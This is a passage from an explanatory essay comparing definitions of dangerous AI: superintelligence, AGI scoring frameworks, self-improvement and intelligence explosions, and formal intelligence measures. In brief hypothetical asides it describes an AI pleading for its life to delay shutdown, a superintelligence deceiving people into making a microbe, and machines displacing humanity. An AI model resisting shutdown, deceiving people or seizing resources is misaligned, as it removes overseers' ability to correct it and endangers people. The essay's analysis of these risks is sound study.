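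Developers may be able to improve a system's conduct without settling whether it feels anything. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the J-space. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement, though only partly on a test of deception. This is evidence that information available to the model for reasoning can guide its behaviour without relying on empathy.

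Consciousness bears more directly on what people owe a system. If switching off an AI might wrong it, its operators have a reason to hesitate, which could be dangerous in an emergency. Their decision depends on whether they believe the system is conscious, so an unconscious planner that could convincingly plead for its life might gain as much time as a conscious one. VanRullen describes people who become attached to chatbots and might harm themselves or others for the sake of the AI's supposed interests. The opposite mistake, treating a conscious system as a mere tool, could cause needless suffering, perhaps on a massive scale. Warning people that chatbots only seem conscious helps prevent the first mistake but makes the second more likely.

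Consciousness also affects how bad a future run by machines would be. Suppose an AI has displaced humanity and filled the world with copies of itself. Whether the copies feel anything makes no difference to the people who died. But if the copies feel nothing, no one is left whose life can go well, whereas conscious copies might flourish or suffer in enormous numbers. To compare these outcomes, we need to know whether the machines' experiences are good or bad for them, which philosophers call valence. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) recommends that researchers ask about valence instead of consciousness, arguing that this would make it easier to assess whether an AI can suffer.

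## Outperforming humans at everything

The most common definition of superintelligence compares a machine's abilities with people's, regardless of how the machine works. I. J. Good gave an early version in 1965, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that such a machine could design even better machines.

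In 1998 Bostrom described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they do worse than one person at many others, such as holding a conversation. His 2014 definition is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". People on different sides of the debate use this wording. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a list of strategically important kinds of AI. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) quotes it before arguing that other threats deserve more attention.

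In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. They make an exception for problems that leave little room to improve on people, such as noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly. An October 2025 public statement against building superintelligence uses a similar definition.

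Good wrote "all", while the later authors wrote "practically every", "virtually all" and "almost every". A system that outperforms humans at everything except cooking therefore fails Good's definition but meets the later ones.

### What Bostrom's wording leaves open

How big a lead counts as "greatly" depends on the scale. *Superintelligence FAQ* compares two invented scales of intelligence on which machines gain two points a year. The wide scale puts the "village idiot" at 60 and Einstein at 200, so machines take 70 years to get from one to the other. The narrow scale, which reflects how long evolution took to produce each kind of mind, puts them at 90 and 100, so machines take five years. A mind as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot would lead him by 140 points on the wide scale and 10 on the narrow one.

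"Virtually all" depends on how someone divides abilities into domains. Sotos illustrates superintelligence with a diagram of 20 domains, in which the machine beats people in 17, or 85%. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* calls this share "coverage":

$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{task families in which the AI has a superhuman margin}}{\text{task families tested}}$$

Suppose a machine beats people in six domains out of ten, so its coverage is 60%. If the examiners merge the other four domains into one, its coverage rises to six out of seven, or 86%, even though the machine has not improved.

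Bostrom's definition doesn't specify who the domains must be "of interest" to. A chef would count cooking, for example, but a general might not. If the phrase means "of interest to people worried about catastrophe", cooking no longer counts and the definition fits their concern better. But someone then has to list the domains that matter for catastrophe, and the definition doesn't include such a list.

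Finally, "humans" could mean average people, the best experts or humanity working together. A machine could know more chemistry than the average adult and still know less than a chemist. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a higher standard for full AGI, based on the ten most knowledgeable and competent people the reader knows of. Even a machine that beat each of those ten might not match a large organisation. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and no individual could have done their work alone. But groups don't always outperform individuals. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

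### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three ways in which a mind could be far more capable than ours.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom notes that nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles a second. A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, though, because one cycle does much less than one neuron firing. Speed helps most with work that needs only thought.

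A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. It is best at problems that people can divide into parts, such as checking a million lines of software.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. This form is the hardest to imagine, but the difference between humans and other animals gives some idea of it. For example, a thousand chimpanzees would not prove a theorem even if they had a thousand years.

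Bostrom expects that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. Until then, the differences between them affect how people should test for superintelligence. A machine that gives the same answers as an expert, but a thousand times faster, gets the same mark as the expert in an untimed exam. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend measuring response speed alongside ability.

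### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that classifies AI systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
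| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

In the grid, superintelligence is the cell for general systems at level 5. The grid resolves two of the questions about Bostrom's wording, since it compares machines with skilled adults and replaces "greatly" with percentiles. But to reach a general level, a system must perform at that level on "most" cognitive tasks, so it is still unclear how many domains it may fail in. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a category between narrow and general, for systems with broad abilities that reach expert level only in some fields.

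### A score across ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. They adapt human tests to cover ten domains, score each domain out of 10 points, and add up the scores. A total of 100% means AGI.

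| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

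As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official website for the framework still gave scores only for these two models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd predicts that GPT-5.4 will do better, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it use tools and work in steps. In October 2025, Adam Khoja, one of the framework's co-authors, estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*).

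The ten domains come from an existing theory, so developers can't pass a system by choosing the domains it is good at, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. But the list is not complete. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with a list of 16 human abilities that also includes smell, touch and control of body movements. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. A system with no sense of taste or smell could therefore score 100% and still be very bad at cooking.

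The score also can't measure superintelligence, because it stops at the level of a highly proficient adult. To compare machines with people further up the human range, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tests to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the share of people the machine beats in each of ten faculties, such as attention, planning and social cognition. A machine at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a good sample probably wouldn't include the full range of human ability, so such a score would not show that the machine had surpassed the best experts.

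### Two systems with the same average

Suppose human experts score 100 in each of ten domains, and two systems both average 120. System A scores 120 in every domain. System B scores 200 in six domains, including strategy, persuasion and hacking, and zero in the other four, which are cooking, singing, painting and wine tasting.

System A outperforms experts in every domain, so it is superintelligent if a 20-point lead counts as "greatly". System B does not qualify, because six domains out of ten are not "virtually all". Yet B looks much more dangerous, because in a conflict with people it would have twice the experts' score in planning, persuasion and hacking, and its inability to sing would be irrelevant.

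Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averages because they let strengths make up for serious weaknesses. His alternative uses a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, and $n$ is the number of domains. When $p=1$, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give weak domains more influence. At $p=0$, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. A single score of zero would make this mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth.

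Fourati used an earlier version of the published scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%. GPT-5's score falls to 50% at $p=0.5$ and 16% at $p=0$. Its average over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

Fourati's scores stop at 100, but his formula also works for our two systems:

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average ($p=1$) | 120 | 120 |
| Average with each score capped at 100 | 100 | 60 |
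| Fourati's average at $p=0.5$ | 120 | 72 |
| Geometric mean ($p=0$) | 120 | about 0.1 |

Fourati's method is reasonable for measuring generality, but it makes estimates of danger worse, because the more heavily it penalises gaps, the safer B appears. No formula that treats all ten domains alike can solve this problem. If B's zeros were in strategy, persuasion, hacking and planning instead, B would be far less of a threat, but every number in the table would stay the same.

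The Levels of AGI grid is also unreliable for B, because B's rating depends on how many domains count as "most". B is superhuman, at level 5, if six domains out of ten are enough, but doesn't even reach level 1 if "most" means seven.

Fox's all-but-cooking system shows the same thing with only one missing skill. If goals conflict, being far better than people at everything is sufficient for concern, because "everything" includes whatever skills the conflict requires. It isn't necessary, because some skills play no part in the conflict. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for one missing skill but not for B's four. It can also miss the planner without consciousness, if that planner is superhuman only at making and carrying out plans. The definition does correctly include the fixed superhuman system and exclude the chess engine, the airport train, the virus and the stalled self-improver.

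### Uneven ability in current systems

Real systems look more like B than A, though their gaps are in different places. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Khoja and Hiscott explain that its training ended before people used it, so it could not keep learning from experience as an employee does. They also report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text instead of images, so the form of a problem can affect how hard it is for a model.

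Newer models are uneven as well. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) collected results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The model solved 82.9% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. It passed only 18.1% of AutomationBench, though this was the best result of the ten models listed. On a test of whether models notice nonsense, it detected 27.3% and ranked 59th out of 158. The tests differ in difficulty and the figures include no human scores, so they can't show where the model is above or below human level. But its rankings, first on one test and 59th on another, show that it is uneven even compared with other models.

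A model can also know more facts than others but be worse at avoiding false claims. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, GPT-5.5 achieved the highest accuracy the company had recorded on a knowledge test as of April 2026, but did worse than other leading models on hallucination, which means stating false information as fact.

Individual gaps can close quickly, as GPT-5's mathematics score shows. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. They give the example of an AI that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and say its "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do.

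### Savants

Sotos extends the argument about narrow ability by claiming that narrow systems will make catastrophe possible before any superintelligence exists. He calls software a "savant" if it greatly outperforms humans in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are savants.

Sotos starts by distinguishing an intelligence from the means by which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories, computer networks or words. He argues that an intelligence without such means can't hurt anyone. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus and could kill a million people in two years. A malicious person with savant software could likewise use means that already exist. Sotos is most worried about biotechnology, because software can help people search for dangerous microbes and many people may soon be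 able to make them.

He also argues from the definition that software with superhuman skill in biotechnology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in virtually all domains, including biotechnology. This doesn't quite follow, because one general system could become superhuman in many domains at about the same time. The order he predicts is still plausible, since narrow systems have usually reached superhuman level first.

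Sotos then estimates how much risk a superintelligence would add. If $N$ independent people or machines could end civilisation, and each has a probability $P$ of doing so in any year, the median time that civilisation survives is

$$L = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)} \text{ years.}$$

If 3,000 capable biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance, $L$ is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance would shorten $L$ by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, $L$ is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

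These small effects result from treating the superintelligence as one more biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is equivalent to 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 biologists would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. But Sotos argues that the number of dangerous people may be much larger. About 180,000 people published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, the median would be 3.8 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than a year.

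His conclusion therefore depends on guesses about how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to do it. Publishing papers on genetics doesn't show that someone could end civilisation. The 3.8-year estimate dates from August 2021, and civilisation has now outlasted it. Under the formula, this had about a 40% chance of happening, so civilisation's survival is only weak evidence that the guesses were too high.

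Even if Sotos is right about priorities, superintelligence adds little risk in his model only because the risk from human misuse of biotechnology is already so high. If governments greatly reduced that risk, a superintelligence that could find another way to cause harm would account for a larger share of what remained. A savant has no goal of its own and depends on a person to misuse it, so policing and deterrence can work on that person, but they might not work on a superintelligence.

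Sotos's main point, that a system can be catastrophic without being generally superhuman, does not depend on his calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues also name an AI that can create pandemic pathogens and an AI that can attack critical infrastructure, and say that either could come before or after AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concludes that policy should depend on specific abilities, namely sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. It notes that an AI that failed to qualify as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes could still threaten national security.

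### The case for keeping the definition broad

The broad definition is simple enough for a newcomer to understand without learning a theory of mental abilities. More importantly, it allows no gaps in ability, and nobody knows which gaps are safe.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe, for example, how developers work around GPT-5's lack of long-term memory by giving models very long texts to work from, such as an entire codebase. They doubt that this will be enough for tasks that take days or weeks, though a better workaround might be. A system can also get people to do what it can't, as System B could by hiring a cook. In a scenario of Bostrom's that Sotos discusses, a superintelligence designs a microbe and then recruits or deceives people into making it.

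Someone who lists the dangerous abilities in advance may also leave out one that turns out to be decisive. A system that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains almost certainly has the decisive abilities, so an argument about such a system doesn't need a correct list.

The broad definition would also miss fewer dangerous systems if abilities tended to improve together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite research finding that many AI abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in training. If that pattern continues, a system with B's extreme gaps may never exist, but the uneven scores of current models are a reason to doubt this.

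This defence works for showing that superintelligence would be dangerous, but it is less useful for deciding when to act. By the time a system is far better than people in virtually every domain, it may have been superhuman at hacking and persuasion for years. A system that is strong at AI research might also quickly fix its own remaining weaknesses.

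## The ability to self-improve

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design even better machines. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. According to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good had already described the mechanism in 1959. He was hopeful about it, and his 1965 paper begins by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

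Fox's fifth candidate defines the AI to worry about as one that can improve itself. This definition is appealing because self-improvement could lead to all the other abilities, so there is no need to list the dangerous ones. It also identifies the danger early, while the system may still be weaker than people.

Around 2000, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code. A seed AI can start far less capable than a person. It only has to find improvements that make it better at finding further improvements, after which its makers' skill no longer limits it. A chess engine that rewrote its code to play faster wouldn't qualify, because playing chess faster doesn't help it write code.

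### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's one-sentence assertion of an intelligence explosion into an argument whose premises critics can dispute one at a time. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

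1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities, as a nuclear war or a decision to halt research might.

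Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

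The third premise contains Good's idea. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount $\delta$. If it is also a better designer, it can create a system that exceeds it by at least $\delta$, and that system can do the same. After enough steps, the result is AI++. This argument assumes the "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

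Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption and describes how it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the improvements never stop, but together they raise intelligence by only about 21%.

He also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs one ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability. Any other ability, such as making weapons or taking over the world, will grow explosively only if it tends to increase along with the first. A machine could therefore become ever better at programming without becoming much better at persuading people.

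### How fast intelligence would grow

A simple equation shows what an explosion requires:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^k$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $t$ is time in years, and $c$ sets the initial pace. The exponent $k$ describes the return on what Yudkowsky calls "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system uses its intelligence to create more intelligence. Doubling $I$ multiplies the pace of improvement by $2^k$. The table starts with $I = 1$ and $c = 0.5$.

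| $k$ | Effect of doubling $I$ on the pace | $I$ after 1 year | $I$ after 4 years | $I$ after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | Twice as fast | 1.6 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 2 | Four times as fast | 2 | Infinite after 2 years | – |

When $k$ is below 1, intelligence keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. When $k$ is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same, as with compound interest. When $k$ is above 1, the percentage rises, and the solution to the equation reaches infinity after $1/(c(k-1))$ years. A real system would run into physical limits first, but Chalmers thinks human minds are unlikely to be near those limits.

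Feedback alone is not enough for an explosion, since all three rows have it. We may not be able to tell from early measurements which row we are in, because the first two give nearly the same result after a year. Even if $k$ is above 1, takeoff need not be sudden. With $k = 1.1$, the equation takes 20 years to reach infinity.

The equation also requires a scale on which a system with $I = 4$ is four times as intelligent as one with $I = 1$, and no one has such a scale. Existing intelligence scores may be no better suited to ratios than the Celsius scale, on which 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10 degrees. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

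The choice of scale can create or remove an explosion. If $k = 1$, the logarithm of $I$ rises by 0.5 every year, which doesn't look like an explosion. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the reverse example of a chess program whose score $I$ improves steadily towards 1, which is perfect play. If we replace $I$ with $1/(1-I)$, the score goes to infinity, although the program is only getting slightly better at chess.

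Chalmers acknowledges this problem and restricts his argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence. This excludes some artificial scales but doesn't supply a unit for measuring intelligence. A critic writing for the think tank IEET complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. His paper defines them, but only by comparison with humans and mice.

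### Diminishing returns and limits

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns make such growth unlikely to last. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, and each later advance takes more work. Economic history supports him. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. In the equation, this corresponds to a $k$ well below 1.

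The best reply is that better AI can do more AI research, whereas the products of those industries, such as tractors, couldn't do research. This adds a second source of feedback, which may or may not be strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. History is therefore a reason to expect a low $k$, but not enough to determine its value for AI.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks for limits in what a self-improving system has to do. He starts from a formula of Bostrom's:

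$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$O$ is the effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If a system's effort grows with its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might grow with intelligence too. If it grows in proportion, the two effects largely cancel out, and intelligence eventually rises by roughly the same amount each year.

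To find out whether this is likely, he considers prediction, which almost any plan requires. A system can become better at predicting in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no more accurately than a perfect calculation.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions, but before it has any data, it has no grounds for choosing them.
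- It can use more informative data, which it has to get from the outside world.

A program that only rewrites its own code will therefore eventually stop improving at prediction. To improve further, it needs new hardware or new data, and these may become harder to find. Benthall concludes that concern about AI should focus on who can store and use data, though he says his argument isn't decisive.

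His argument is convincing for a program with no access to the outside world, but weaker for a system that can buy chips and run experiments. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, an agent with almost any goal would have reason to do both. The limits could also be far above human level. Even steady growth would eventually take a system past human level, though it would give people more time to respond.

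### What people outside would see

Hutter raises a different problem, which is whether anyone would be able to tell that an intelligence explosion was happening. He starts by separating it from an explosion of speed. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and they run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. All the doublings together take

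$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years.}$$

If a virtual world and its inhabitants sped up together, the inhabitants would notice only that the world outside had slowed down. People outside could record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but they would keep falling further behind. Eventually they might see what looked like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. Neither group would observe an increase in intelligence, so Hutter asks in what sense intelligence would have increased.

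This is a good reason not to define dangerous AI as AI that is undergoing an intelligence explosion, but it isn't a reason to worry less about the danger. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes increasingly efficient computers. In an outward explosion, the computers take over more and more matter, and people have to compete with them for resources. People would know they were losing even if they couldn't recognise the machines' behaviour as intelligent.

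Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. Skill at noughts and crosses does, since nobody can improve on perfect play, and so does a formal measure of intelligence that he helped to create. He doubts that humans are close to the maximum but can't rule it out. He adds that even near the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race.

### AI doing AI research

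AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Most figures on how much this helps come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives several for its Claude models, along with reasons to be cautious about these figures.

| Measure | Anthropic's own figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026; low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines of code, whatever their value |
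| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Research staff's output with AI, compared with no AI | About 4 times (median answer of 130 employees) | Staff estimated it themselves, and the true gain was probably lower |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs 4 to 8 hours to reach 4 times | Depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves |
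| Choosing a better next step than a human researcher | 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 | Covers only moments when the researcher took a detour |

The last comparison came out quite differently in a separate set of 127 moments when the human made a good choice. The models' suggestions were better in only about 20% of them. Another Claude model judged both sets.

Anthropic also gave Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, for roughly $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer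 cleanly to full-sized models.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but the company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these percentages.

That finding is compatible with large gains in coding. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes coding eight times faster, the project takes $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{9}{16}$ of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already encountered an example, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

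In the same month OpenAI claimed, also by its own assessment, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to a chart from OpenAI, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher's AI spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Researchers are using the systems much more, but the chart doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

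An outside test gave a less impressive result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. METR then let six AI models work on a version that people had already highly optimised, with a budget of up to $10,000, and the models made only small contributions.

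A model can make one program run 52 times as fast and barely improve another because the first has more easy improvements left. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches picks quickly at first, then runs out of apples it can reach. Later robots can pick more only if they can reach higher.

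### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Two members of Cunningham's team note in a research update for METR (2026) that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or faster-than-exponential growth. So far, it is happening only in the first sense.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the AIs' ability to find them.

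Their model measures progress in algorithmic efficiency, which increases when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Because computing power has a unit, this avoids part of the problem with the simple growth equation. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$r \times e \times s > 1.$$

Here $r$ is how strongly efficiency responds to research effort, $e$ is how much research effort gains from more capable AI, and $s$ is how much capability gains from greater efficiency. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Stretching that scale would change $e$ and $s$ in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

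Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate $s$ at about 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and the index. The product is greater than 1 if $e$ is more than about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

To see how close this is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers little help at the start and use Anthropic's fourfold figure for the later gain. The increase per point is

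$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%.$$

A gain of 15% per point would have made researchers about nine times as productive. The feedback therefore seems too weak to sustain an acceleration, and if Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains, it is even weaker. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

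Several bottlenecks could stop an acceleration after it starts. AI researchers may need more computing power for experiments than companies can provide, or models may need data that they can't produce themselves. The improvement could also stay narrow, because the feedback requires only skill at AI research. A company's models might become far better at making algorithms efficient while improving slowly at everything else. The METR update does not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and it says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

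### A route and a warning sign

Fox gives two counterexamples to self-improvement as a definition of dangerous AI: a harmless system that improves itself but stalls below human level, and a dangerous superhuman system that cannot improve itself. The ability to self-improve is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for danger, even when goals conflict. According to *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, self-improvement interests us because of the superintelligence that results.

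A defender of this definition could require that the improvement continue past human level. This excludes systems whose self-improvement stalls before that point, but only by requiring superhuman ability, and it still leaves out superhuman systems that don't improve themselves. A looser definition that counted any improvement through a system's own activity would include harmless programs, such as one that learns noughts and crosses by playing against itself.

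Self-improvement is more plausible as a route to superintelligence, and Fox considers it the most likely one. But developers could also reach superhuman ability by training larger models on more data, with little help from AI.

The best defence of the definition is that people can act on self-improvement in time. In the growth equation with $k = 2$, intelligence takes a year to double from 1 to 2, reaches 20 after 1.9 years, and becomes infinite about five weeks later. People who wait for clearly superhuman ability may have only weeks to respond, but they could notice the feedback growing much earlier by tracking how much AI contributes to AI research. Some company safety rules and bills accordingly set thresholds for AI's role in AI research.

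This is a strong reason to monitor self-improvement, but a warning sign can be useful without defining the danger. Some systems that improve themselves may be harmless, and others may become dangerous without improving themselves, so people who rely on this sign also need to watch for the second kind.

For now, any warning that AI is improving itself depends largely on what AI companies choose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

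## Formal measures of intelligence

Arguments about an intelligence explosion need a scale of intelligence, but no agreed scale exists. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define one that would apply to humans, animals and any possible machine. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This statement is Fox's sixth candidate, and the formula they built from it is his seventh.

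### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange in turns between an agent and an environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. They use rewards for the same reason that dog trainers give treats, which is that a tester can't explain a goal in words to every agent.

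In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the guess is right, the agent keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

The first part of the formula is $V(\pi,\mu)$, the expected total reward for agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so no environment can outweigh the others through enormous rewards.

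The second part is $K(\mu)$, the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a short program can print it by repeating one instruction, while a trillion random digits are complex because any program that prints them has to contain nearly all of them.

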